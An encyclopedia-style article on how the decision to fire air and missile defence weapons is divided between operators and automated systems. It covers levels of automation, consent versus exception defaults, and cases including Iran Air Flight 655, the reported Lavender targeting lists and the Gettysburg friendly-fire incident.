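# Management by consent and management by exception in weapon engagement

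## Supervisory control, levels of automation and engagement authority

Management by consent and management by exception are two ways of dividing the decision to fire a weapon between a person and an automated system. Under management by consent, the system may find a target and propose a shot, but it fires only after a person approves. Under management by exception, the system fires unless a person stops it in time. The terms come from aviation, where Charles Billings of NASA used them for cockpit automation. Among weapons, the distinction matters most in air and missile defence, where a crew may have only minutes or seconds to respond to an approaching object, and a mistake can lead to the loss of the defended site or a friendly aircraft.

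### One track, two arrangements

Suppose a radar beside an airfield picks up an object 50 kilometres away, closing at 250 metres per second. It will arrive in 200 seconds. The battery's software tracks the object, compares its speed, height and heading with stored patterns, and labels it a hostile cruise missile. The operator doubts the label because a friendly aircraft is due back from roughly that direction, and with a failed transponder it might look much the same on her screen. She calls the headquarters that controls the sector, but nobody answers for a minute.

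If the battery works by consent, her screen shows a proposed engagement and a button to approve it. She doesn't press it while she waits, so no interceptor launches. If the object is a missile and the call takes too long, the missile hits the airfield. If the battery works by exception, the screen shows the same proposal with a thirty-second countdown and a button to stop the launch. She has no proof that the object is friendly, so she lets the countdown finish and an interceptor launches. If the object was the returning aircraft, the battery has committed fratricide, a mistaken attack on its own side.

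In both cases the operator had the same information and waited. The outcomes differ because of the default, which is what the system does if the operator does not answer. The battery with the counter has a default-to-act timeout, so it fires when the timer runs out unless someone has objected. Neither default is safe in general. Holding fire is better if the object is an aircraft and worse if it is a missile, and the operator's difficulty is that she cannot tell which it is.

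### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from the decision to fire until intercept or impact. Many steps come before that decision, and people can act at each one, though not with equal effect.

The engagement sequence begins when a sensor registers a return from something in the air. People shape this step mostly in advance, by choosing where the radar stands, which sector it searches and whether it transmits. Software, or sometimes an operator, must then determine that a series of returns belongs to one object before the system creates a track, which is a record of that object's position, speed and assumed identity. An operator can also open a track by hand, delete one that looks like clutter, or merge two that seem to represent a single aircraft.

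Classification determines what kind of object it is, such as a ballistic missile, a helicopter or a drone. The software usually does this with rules about speed, height and trajectory, written and loaded long before the object appeared. Identification determines whose it is. The evidence includes a transponder's reply or silence, the object's position relative to agreed flight corridors, reports from other units, and occasionally visual inspection by a pilot sent to look. An operator can correct either label if she has time to find evidence that it is wrong.

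The decision to engage comes next, and it also depends on the rules of engagement, the number of interceptors left and the value of what lies in the object's path. At this stage an operator can approve or veto the engagement, and a higher headquarters can also order the battery to hold fire. Launch follows within moments. The crew may still be able to interrupt the firing sequence until the interceptor moves, but after that it can only limit the consequences.

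Whether an operator can stop an interceptor after launch depends partly on how it is guided. Some interceptors need a ground radar to steer them or illuminate the target, so the crew can withdraw that support. Others find the target on their own after launch. Some weapons can therefore be aborted, by a destruct command or by cutting off guidance, while others cannot. The last moment at which an operator can usefully press a stop button depends on the missile as much as on the software.

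### The operator as supervisor

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer from the US Army Research Laboratory, traces how air defence crews came to work this way. In earlier decades, gun crews filled the air with shells and coordinated little with one another. Missiles were too expensive to use like that, so commanders wanted the best-placed unit to fire only one or two at each incoming aircraft, and computers took on the job of matching units to targets. By the 1970s a command system could recommend which unit should fire at which target. The Patriot air defence system, which the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, put part of the decision logic into the weapon itself. Its operators spend less effort working the weapon against one threat after another and more managing a stock of launchers and missiles through a computer.

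Engineers call this supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), reporting on a US National Research Council workshop in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compare it to an office in which a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, the computer closes the control loop itself, sensing, acting, sensing the result and adjusting under a blanket authorisation from the person. In a looser sense, the computer only processes data for the person or works out the details of a command. Sheridan and Hennessy add that the two may look alike to the supervisor, who sees and does everything through the computer in either case.

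Supervisory control grew out of work by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, on controlling distant spacecraft, which nobody on the ground can steer in real time because signals take too long to arrive. According to Hawley and colleagues, his solution was to split the intelligence between the ground and the vehicle. Sheridan notes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that this helps even without a signal delay, because a remote arm sometimes has to react faster than its human operator can to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object. The case for automating air defence is much the same, because the target is too fast for the crew even when they are sitting beside the launcher.

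Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five tasks, which might run as follows in an air defence battery. The crew plans what to defend and against what. It teaches (or instructs) the computer by loading the criteria for hostile tracks and choosing an operating mode. It monitors the screen while the system works, making small adjustments, and intervenes when something looks wrong. Afterwards it learns from what happened. Three loops of different lengths connect these tasks: monitoring feeds back into itself within moments, an intervention usually leads to new instructions, and learning changes the next plan at long intervals.

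The choice between consent and exception determines where in this cycle the firing decision falls. Under consent, the operator must act in every engagement. Under exception, she only monitors unless she chooses to intervene, so the decision to fire on a given kind of object lies largely in the planning and teaching, which may have taken place days earlier and in another room.

Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of supervisory control is a case of management by exception. Lift doors close automatically unless the operator sees a passenger approaching and presses a button to stop them. This works well because the operator can see the passenger, the doors are slow, and a mistake does very little harm.

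### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for such arrangements comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A teleoperator is a machine that extends a person's senses and hands to a remote place, and the subject of the work was the remote control of underwater vehicles, especially their sensors and mechanical arms, for searching the seabed and recovering objects. Weapons were not the topic. Sheridan reworded the scale over the years; in the 1992 version, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, the levels run roughly like this:

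1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a restricted time to veto, then acts automatically.
7. It acts automatically and must then inform the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
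9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It does everything and ignores the person.

Level 5 is management by consent. It is closer to level 4 than the numbering suggests, since in a modern battery a crew member may need only a single press either to follow a suggestion or to approve it. More importantly, neither level allows a launch without that press. By level 5 the computer has also narrowed the possible actions to one, so the operator can accept or refuse it, but the scale does not guarantee that she will see the alternatives.

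Level 6 is management by exception with a veto window, which runs from the moment an operator can know of an intended engagement to the last moment it can be stopped. The scale does not specify the window's length, so two seconds and two minutes both count as level 6, provided the system acts when the time is up.

At level 7 the operator learns of the shot after it has happened. She can do nothing about that engagement, though she may be able to change the mode before the next one.

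Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, makes the same distinctions by how much authority a supervisor grants a subordinate. With "approval" authority, the subordinate must submit a plan and cannot proceed until the supervisor accepts it. With "override" authority, the subordinate proceeds until the supervisor steps in, perhaps after an agreed waiting period. With "inform" authority, the subordinate only has to report, and the supervisor cannot override. Miller cautions only about override authority, where there is no guarantee that a person can intervene in time or that the intervention will not itself upset the system.

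The undersea origin is relevant to that warning. In the late 1970s, Sheridan's laboratory was building a manipulator system that let an operator record the motions for taking a nut off a bolt and dropping it into a box. The operator could then run the program and, if it went wrong, press a stop button that froze the arm until she told it to continue. A late veto in such work results in a dropped nut. An interceptor in flight cannot be paused this way, and a stop command that arrives after launch is at best an order to destroy it.

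### A level for each stage

A single level of automation for a whole system obscures differences between its functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. The level of automation at each stage can be high or low, more or less independently of the others.

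For the battery at the airfield, the stages match the steps of an engagement fairly well. Detection and tracking belong to acquisition, classification and identification to analysis, and launch and guidance to action. A designer can fully automate the first two stages and still put the decision at level 5. The operator can then refuse the shot, but she decides based on a label that the software chose. If the label is wrong and nothing else on the screen contradicts it, approving the shot is the correct response to what she sees, even though the information is false. Hawley and colleagues attribute Patriot's fratricides in the Gulf wars, particularly in 2003, to misclassified tracks.

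Weapons with this mixed profile are on the market. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the Turkish company STM describes its small attack drone, the Kargu, as using computer vision to identify and track targets while requiring a human operator to engage them. In the four-stage model, this is a high level of automation for analysis but not for decision.

As Hawley and colleagues summarise them, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens want designers to choose the level of automation for each stage by weighing the automation's reliability, the consequences if it fails, and its effects on the operator's workload, alertness and skill. They also hold that keeping a person actively involved can be worth some loss of performance compared with what full automation might achieve in theory.

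### What the scales leave out

The main criticism of such scales is that they describe a relation between person and machine but very little of what has been handed over. Miller illustrates this with a travel booking. An assistant told only that the boss must get to Los Angeles on Monday has more freedom than one told to book a flight through a particular website, non-stop if possible, and to add a car and a hotel. Likewise, an assistant who may make $5,000 decisions has more freedom than one who needs approval for anything over $100. Miller therefore considers the breadth of the task and the resources that go with it, as well as the level of authority.

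A commander may approve each interceptor separately, or approve the defence of an airfield for the next hour with up to eight interceptors. Both are approvals, so both could be called level 5. But after the broader approval, the system chooses targets and fires at them without asking anyone, which is level 6 or higher for each target. The meaning of "consent" and "exception" therefore depends on what the person is consenting to. Here, both terms apply to a single engagement.

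Other critics object to the ladder itself, because it suggests that more automation always means less human control. It also has a weak predictive record. In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, so that predictions don't match real-life observations. Sheridan himself later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the level descriptions.

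These objections seem strong against inferring an operator's performance from a level number, but weaker against using the scale as a vocabulary. The step from level 5 to level 6 marks a real change, because from level 6 up the weapon can fire without anyone acting. Noel Sharkey has since drawn up a shorter, five-level scale for weapons alone.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military and policy writers mostly use simpler terms. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot fire without her, "on the loop" if she watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if she can do neither. On the ten-level scale, she is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop at levels 7 to 10.

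The loop terms match the levels of automation only roughly. "In the loop" covers both an officer who picks a target from a full set of options and one who accepts the only option offered. Level 7 is also hard to classify. An operator who learns of each launch afterwards, but can switch the battery to another mode, is out of the loop for the shot just fired and arguably on it for the battle as a whole. Descriptions of the Kargu show how easily people slide from one term to another. STM's statement that an operator must engage the target describes a person in the loop. An engineer on the project told CEPA that the drone is not programmed to attack without human supervision, which would be equally true of a weapon with a person only on the loop.

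Engineers also use the phrase in another sense, in which the loop is the cycle of sensing and acting. Once a computer runs that cycle, the operator is outside the loop, even if she approves every shot. Hawley and colleagues use "out-of-the-loop familiarity" for what tends to follow, when a person who no longer runs a process by hand is slower to notice that something is wrong and slower to take over. She has lost situation awareness, her grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next, though she may still formally be in the loop.

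### Authority, ability and responsibility

Much of this confusion comes from using the word "control" for several things. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues treat control, ability, authority and responsibility as related but separate concepts, and that separation is worth keeping for weapons.

Ability is having the means and skill to do something, and authority is the right to do it. Engagement authority is the right to decide to fire on a particular target. A battery in automatic mode is able to launch whether or not anyone has authorized it to, while a general may have the authority to order a launch without knowing how to work the console. Responsibility is the duty to see that the action is done properly and to answer for it if it is not. It stays with people and institutions because nobody can discipline a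 fire-control computer or put it on trial.

Authority, ability and responsibility do not always coincide. In the airfield example, standing orders give the operator the authority to stop the launch, but she has only part of the ability. Her stop button works, but thirty seconds is not enough time for her to find out what the object is. Her responsibility depends on what her superiors wrote down beforehand, and possibly on what a board of inquiry concludes afterwards. Hawley and colleagues ask designers to make it clear to operators at all times whether the human or the computer is in charge of a given action. This is hard with a veto because the answer changes when the counter reaches zero.

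## Management by consent: the system waits for approval

### A rule for airline cockpits

By the end of the 1980s, two pilots could fly an airliner across an ocean while doing very little. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) worried about how detached such pilots might become, and he arranged the ways they could share the work with the aircraft along a "control-management continuum". At one end, the pilot flies by hand without help. Assisted and shared control come next, with computers smoothing or limiting the pilot's inputs. A pilot who switches on the autopilot becomes a manager. In management by delegation, she gives the autopilot a heading, an altitude or a path, and the aircraft follows it for as long as it can. Management by consent comes next, followed by management by exception and, at the far end, autonomous operation, which needs no attention from the pilot.

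Under management by consent, as Billings defined it, the automation works on its own once given its goals, but it needs the manager's consent before it begins each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. In his example, the Airbus A320, the crew can program the descent in advance, but the aircraft will not leave its cruising altitude until a pilot enables the descent. Billings knew of no earlier case of consent in aircraft automation.

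Billings saw two main advantages in management by consent. Pilots who must give consent stay involved and know what the system is about to do. They can also intervene if the action is wrong at that moment, even if it was right when they programmed it. He thought consent might matter more once "smart" decision-making systems arrived, because it would let people monitor those systems and limit their influence.

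Billings warned, and repeated in his guidelines for designers, that consent has to be informed and that nobody yet knew how to stop it from becoming perfunctory. In one accident he reviewed, a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats retracted, killing 154 people. The crew had not used the checklist that would have revealed the problem, and the automatic warning failed to sound. Manufacturers had installed such warnings as a second line of defence, but Billings suspected that pilots had come to rely on them as the first. People can stop checking a system's proposals in much the same way, because when the proposals are nearly always right, checking them nearly always turns out to have been unnecessary. Adding more buttons does not solve the problem, since Billings observed that pilots resent tasks that exist only to prove they are still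 there, and find ways round them. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter later tested how well airline pilots catch bad proposals before approving them.

Management by consent is also less risky in an A320 than in a weapon system. If the pilot does nothing, the aircraft stays level, and she can usually enable the descent a little later. She also has evidence from outside the system, especially the clearance from air traffic control. A weapon operator who withholds consent may lose the site she is defending, and most of what she knows about the target comes from the same system that recommends shooting at it.

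### What makes an approval a decision

Billings did not spell out what "informed" requires. For a weapon, an approval seems to count as a decision only if the operator knows what the system proposes to fire at and on what evidence, and has time to judge the proposal. She must also be able to stop the system from firing by refusing, without facing a penalty so heavy that nobody in her position would refuse.

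In the airfield example, suppose the operator's battery works by consent and the object is 200 seconds away. Her screen shows the object's speed, height and heading, the lack of a transponder signal, and the rule that led the software to label it a hostile missile. She has about two minutes to think. If she refuses, nothing launches, and her commander has promised to back any refusal made in good faith. She remembers that a friendly aircraft is due back, sees that the height would fit that aircraft as well as a missile, and decides to hold fire, though she may be wrong.

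If the screen instead shows only a red symbol, the word "hostile" and an approve button, she still has her doubt about the returning aircraft but no evidence to test it against. Her approval would only repeat the software's classification.

An operator may have all the information she needs but too little time to use it. If an object comes out from behind a ridge two kilometres away at 250 metres per second, she has eight seconds to respond. In that time she follows a drill, and most of the judgement in it is that of whoever designed it.

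An operator can lose the ability to refuse an engagement even when the screen still has a refuse button. Suppose that refusing only clears the proposal, and the software raises it again every five seconds for as long as the track keeps its hostile label. The operator refuses eleven times, but the twelfth time she is busy with another track and presses approve to get rid of the message.

Penalties for refusing need more careful treatment, because refusing can always lead to harm. If the object is a missile, people at the airfield may die, and the operator is supposed to weigh that risk. A penalty becomes a problem when it follows refusal whether or not the refusal was right. If a commander demands a written justification for every refusal and none for any approval, approving is safer for the operator's career even when the object is an aircraft that should not be engaged.

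Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, propose an overlapping list of conditions. They want operators to understand the situation and how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses. They also want operators to be able to abort, and to scrutinise the machine's choices instead of over-trusting them. Including weaknesses is a useful addition, because an operator who doesn't know that the software sometimes mislabels returning aircraft may read all the evidence on her screen and still miss what is wrong with it. The list does not include penalties, though, and an operator who understands everything may still protect herself by approving a shot she doubts.

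### One target, a list, a class

People approve engagements one at a time, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, or in bulk, by list or by class.

In batch approval, the system presents a list of particular targets and a person approves them together. This can still be full consent if she examines each entry, but a longer list does not give her more time. If she has one minute for ten tracks, she has six seconds for each, and if she looks closely at two, she approves the other eight on trust. An entry that was correct when she approved it at noon may also be wrong by the time the weapon arrives at midnight.

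Some approvers check only a sample of the list. This tells them roughly how often the list is wrong, but not which of the unchecked entries are wrong. If 90 percent of the sample is correct, an approver who then approves the rest of a list of people to kill accepts that about one in ten of them is a mistake.

A person can also approve a class of targets in advance, when the targets may not yet exist as tracks. A commander who approves an airfield's defence for the next hour has judged a kind of threat, and the software later determines which objects fit it. This becomes management by exception when nobody has to act between the system selecting a particular object and the weapon firing, and there is a veto only if someone can still stop the launch.

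A device that runs until someone switches it off is the clearest case of management by exception. A battery in automatic mode is therefore not a consent system just because its crew could have turned the mode off. Billings used "consent" more loosely when he remarked that one could argue that even the yaw damper, a device that steadies an aircraft's nose from side to side, works by consent in older aircraft because pilots can switch it off. By that reasoning, nearly everything would work by consent.

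The border between approving one engagement and authorising a class of them is somewhat blurred. If an operator is already watching an object and authorises fire on "anything in this corridor within the next thirty seconds", she has in effect approved one engagement. The wider the class and the longer the authorisation lasts, the less her approval concerns any particular target.

### Iran Air Flight 655

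On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airfield. Seven minutes later two missiles from the ship brought the airliner down, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately throughout, and it did not fire on its own. People proposed and approved the shot, and the captain turned the firing key himself.

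The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the sequence from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The crew detected the aircraft at 47 nautical miles. About three minutes later, word spread through the combat centre that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, because an operator's equipment had briefly registered a military transponder code. The airliner was sending only a civilian one. The operator had set his equipment to accept replies from the area of Bandar Abbas and had not adjusted it as the target moved, so he may have picked up another aircraft on or near the airfield.

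When the aircraft was 28 miles away, the ship told the regional commander that it meant to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The ship sent warnings over military and civilian distress frequencies but got no answer. At 20 miles the captain, Will Rogers, held fire because he had no supporting electronic evidence. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a crew member began to report that it was descending. It was climbing, and his own console would have shown this. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the same figures in front of him but passed the report on without checking them. Rogers decided to fire. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor.

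Rogers's decision met one condition for an informed approval, because he had a real option to refuse and had used it at 20 miles. But General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, calculated that Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four minutes and had less than one minute to decide. During that time he was also directing the gunboat battle, with one of his guns out of action. Above all, his information was wrong. The large displays that he and his senior officers used could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him.

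Crist also noted that Rogers practised "command by negation" on his ship, in which subordinates go ahead unless their superior objects. This is management by exception among people. The launch needed consent, but Rogers based his decision on reports that stood unless somebody challenged them. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else challenged its identification as an F-14.

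Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last one, that the aircraft was diving towards the ship, might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this report alone would have settled the matter. Even without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Both men thought Rogers made the correct decision to fire, given the information he had.

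If Crowe is right, the case is more troubling for management by consent, because requiring approval does not stop the approver from treating doubt as a reason to shoot. Crist's account suggests that a glance at the right console might have saved the airliner. But in Crowe's account, Rogers needed proof that the aircraft was harmless, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told a news conference that the clear evidence never came. The equipment would not have fired unless Rogers acted, but he believed he had a duty to protect his ship, so his unresolved doubt became a reason to shoot as the aircraft came closer.

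The false picture of the aircraft also persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public account. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor at between 400 and 475 miles per hour.

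### Twenty seconds for each name

*‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, describes approval under quite different conditions. Published in April, it presents the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described Lavender as a program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants.

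Lavender produced lists of suspected militants but did not fire weapons. According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found 90 percent of them correct, after which the army gave sweeping approval to use the lists. From then on, they said, the only required check on a supposed junior militant was to confirm that the target was a man, on the reasoning that any woman must be an error because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer identified as B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate examination of expected civilian deaths still followed.

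At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. The check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who had borrowed a militant's phone, which B. described as a common error. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those marked did not belong there. There is little reason to think it held, because the sample was tested at one threshold and B. said the army attacked at a lower one on days when targets ran short. A lower threshold brings in people who resemble known militants less closely.

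On this account, the officers' approval was hardly informed at all. They did not have to look at the underlying intelligence, and they had grounds for refusing only if the voice on the phone was a woman's. B. said that superiors shouted at them for more targets. They were short of time because the list was long and strikes were in demand. Aboard the *Vincennes*, Rogers had under a minute because an aircraft was approaching at five or six miles a minute, but the men on Lavender's list were mostly at home at night when the bombs fell, and nothing about them required a decision in 20 seconds.

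The officers also described batch approval. One said that, on his own initiative, he had added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked targets and alerted officers when they came home. Another used the term "broad hunting" for copying names from the lists into the system and waiting to see whom the army could kill. How much anyone decided after the alert is unclear. In one passage, a targeting officer receives the alert and marks the house for bombing. But B. said that officers did not go through the targets one by one, and that a marked man became a target as soon as he was home. In the first account, an officer still approves each strike, even if with little scrutiny. In the second, the decision about each man is made almost entirely in the earlier bulk approval, although aircrews still had to drop the bombs.

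The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the Guardian. It said that it does not use an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the "system" in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm. UPI (2024) reported that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended the use of Lavender a few days after the story appeared.

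The two accounts contradict each other on what Lavender is. They conflict less than they seem to on the quality of approval, because the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. An army can require independent examination while its officers spend only 20 seconds on it in practice. Outsiders have not been able to establish which of these prevailed, or for how long. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argues that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Lavender and three other digital tools that September and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding strengthens the case for a careful human check, but it does not show how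 long the checks took. The evidence for such brief checks is still the officers' testimony, and the 20-second figure comes mainly from B.

### What an approval guarantees

Because of such problems, some writers argue against relying on last-moment approval for safety. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls it the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because the operator is short of time, under stress, and usually knows no more than the system does. He proposes that people decide beforehand how many missed threats and wrongful attacks they will accept, and build that balance into the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is drifting.

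The *Vincennes* case partly supports Santoro, since people made the mistake despite correct sensor data. Lavender, as the officers describe it, counts against him. People made the important choices in advance, as he recommends, when they set a threshold, tested a sample and accepted an error rate. Then the demand for targets pushed the threshold down. Judgement exercised in advance can become as perfunctory as judgement at the console, and it affects far more people at once. Santoro's argument is also weaker where the operator knows something the system doesn't, such as that a friendly aircraft is due back.

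If the equipment works and each approval covers a single engagement, management by consent guarantees that the weapon does not fire unless a person acts. Nothing launches if the operator is absent, unconscious or undecided. Investigators can also find out who approved a shot. Billings pointed out that nobody can tell a pilot's deliberate decision to do nothing from a failure to act, but this problem does not arise for shots that were approved and fired. However, an approval does not prove that the person exercised judgment. Rogers turned a key after four minutes of bad information, and B., by his own account, approved men as targets after listening for a male voice. To learn whether a person exercised judgment, an investigator would need to know what the approver looked at, how long the approval took, and whether anyone in that role had ever refused.

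## Management by exception: the system acts unless stopped

Under management by exception, unlike management by consent, a proposed engagement goes ahead even if the operator is absent, unconscious or undecided. Billings defined it for aircraft as an arrangement in which the automation can do everything the mission requires, and does so unless the pilot takes exception. Flight management computers already worked this way in 1991. Once the crew had entered a route, the computer would fly all of it. Pilots often had to change its instructions, usually during the descent, because air traffic control had changed the route.

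*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces the idea to the management theorist Frederick Taylor, who recommended in 1911 that an assistant go through every report and mark the unusually good and bad results, so that the manager could ignore the rest. In an automated system, software does the assistant's job. Dekker and Woods point out that this leaves open what counts as an exception. They distinguish an anomaly, which is something odd in the supervised process, such as an unidentified aircraft, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the process may be handling it badly. If a battery is about to shoot down a friendly aircraft, that is an exception, but its software would struggle to flag it because it would have to detect that its own label was wrong.

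### The case for acting without an answer

Airlines wanted automation partly to reduce the pilot's workload, and Billings thought it had done so while also improving safety, reliability and productivity. In a battery, management by exception lets each operator handle more targets. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to judge a proposed engagement, and twelve proposals arrive in a minute. Under management by consent, she can judge three, and the battery doesn't fire at the other nine. Under management by exception, the battery can fire at all twelve while she spends the minute checking the three that look most like mistakes, if she can tell which those are.

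Management by exception limits the delay before launch but does not always shorten it. An operator who approves a shot after eight seconds launches sooner than a battery that waits out a thirty-second countdown. With the countdown, however, a commander planning the defence knows that the interceptor will launch within thirty seconds, however slow the crew is.

The argument that there are too many shots for a person to approve each one is strongest for Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield with interceptors in orbit. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, describe an attack with hundreds of launches, in which each interceptor can reach a missile only while the missile's engine is burning and the interceptor's orbit has brought it within range. They think this leaves no time for a person to decide on each shot. The programme's manager, General Michael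 Guetlein, said in September 2026 that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerates. But the number of shots also undermines management by exception, because nobody could veto hundreds of decisions one by one within seconds.

Armies can sometimes keep up by adding approvers instead. The U.S. Army's air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), gives the example of a commander who, when an air battle intensifies, delegates engagement authority to the leaders of Avenger teams, which fire short-range missiles from vehicles. The leaders then approve shots in parallel, though each probably sees less of the battle than headquarters does.

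The drawback of management by exception is that operators can become detached, as Billings feared pilots would. He suggested consent as one remedy. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, also prefer consent for military command systems, except when almost no time is left. They argue that it keeps the operator engaged and so reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

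### Stopping a launch, a missile or the whole mode

A stop is most useful before launch. For batteries that can engage automatically, the US military display standard *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)* includes an "engage hold" symbol, which marks a track whose automatic engagement is on hold. The interceptor stays on its launcher, and the battery can keep defending against everything else. If the object turns out to be hostile and there is still time to hit it, the operator can release the hold.

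After the interceptor launches, stopping the engagement can at best save the target. In the airfield example, the countdown starts with the object 50 kilometres away, and the battery launches 30 seconds later. If the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, it meets the object after another 34 seconds. The operator's call to headquarters goes through one minute after the countdown starts. If the officer who answers tells her the object is friendly, she has about four seconds to destroy the interceptor, assuming its design allows this.

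She also has to use the right words. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multiservice Brevity Codes* (2002), a list of radio code words for the US armed services, defines "cease engagement" as an order to stop the firing sequence against one target. Missiles already in flight continue to intercept under both that order and "cease fire". Only "hold fire", an emergency order, includes destroying them. Under these definitions, an officer who calls "cease fire" while a missile is chasing a friendly jet has told the crew to let the missile continue its intercept.

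Aborting an engagement can also be a mistake. In a US test on 22 June 2017, a sailor managing a data link wrongly marked the incoming ballistic missile target as friendly, and the SM-3 interceptor destroyed itself in flight, according to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017). A crew can release a mistaken hold on the launcher but cannot reverse a self-destruct.

Switching off the automatic mode prevents all further automatic launches, including those against real missiles. This makes sense when the operator no longer trusts the system's labels in general, for example after it has labeled two friendly aircraft hostile. An interceptor already in the air will continue unless the crew aborts it separately. The crew also immediately becomes responsible for every remaining decision, possibly during a raid.

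A friendly-fire incident in the Red Sea shows how little time separates these cases. Shortly before midnight on 21 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. One crew ejected and lost their jet. The other missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. According to *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Marine Corps Times' report on the Navy's investigation, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an anti-ship missile, and then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire.

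An immediate hold-fire order might have spared one or both jets. An order given five minutes later could protect only aircraft that the ship had not yet fired at. This holds whether the ship was working by consent or by exception, because a hold-fire order depended on people noticing the mistake, believing it was one and speaking up.

### When no answer arrives

Suppose two batteries propose the same shot at the same moment, one by consent and the other by exception with a timer. The operator's state leads to these outcomes:

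| Operator's state | By consent | By exception |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Fires | Fires |
| Objects in time | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Undecided | Holds fire | Fires |
| Attending to something else | Holds fire | Fires |
| Incapacitated | Holds fire | Fires |
| Link lost | Holds fire | Fires |

The batteries do the same thing when an answer reaches them in time, though their launch times may differ by a few seconds. They behave differently only when no answer arrives or an objection comes too late.

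A lost link is an unusual failure because the operator may already have decided to stop the engagement. If she presses the stop button and the signal never reaches the launcher, a battery working by exception fires at a target she has refused. Under management by consent, a broken link can only block an approval. A designer could make the battery hold fire whenever it detects that the link is down, but then an enemy could stop it from firing by jamming the link. The U.S. Army tells its air defence units to plan primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication, and to make sure the backups don't depend on the primary one.

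A human supervisor can remain undecided for longer than any reasonable countdown. Dekker and Woods gave four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher an imagined incident in a future system where aircraft choose their own routes and controllers intervene only in exceptional cases. Two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude. One controller wanted to take command of all incoming traffic, but others objected that this would cause a "mad scramble". If they controlled only the nearest aircraft, they might drive those into the ones behind. Warning everyone would have helped little because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything at all.

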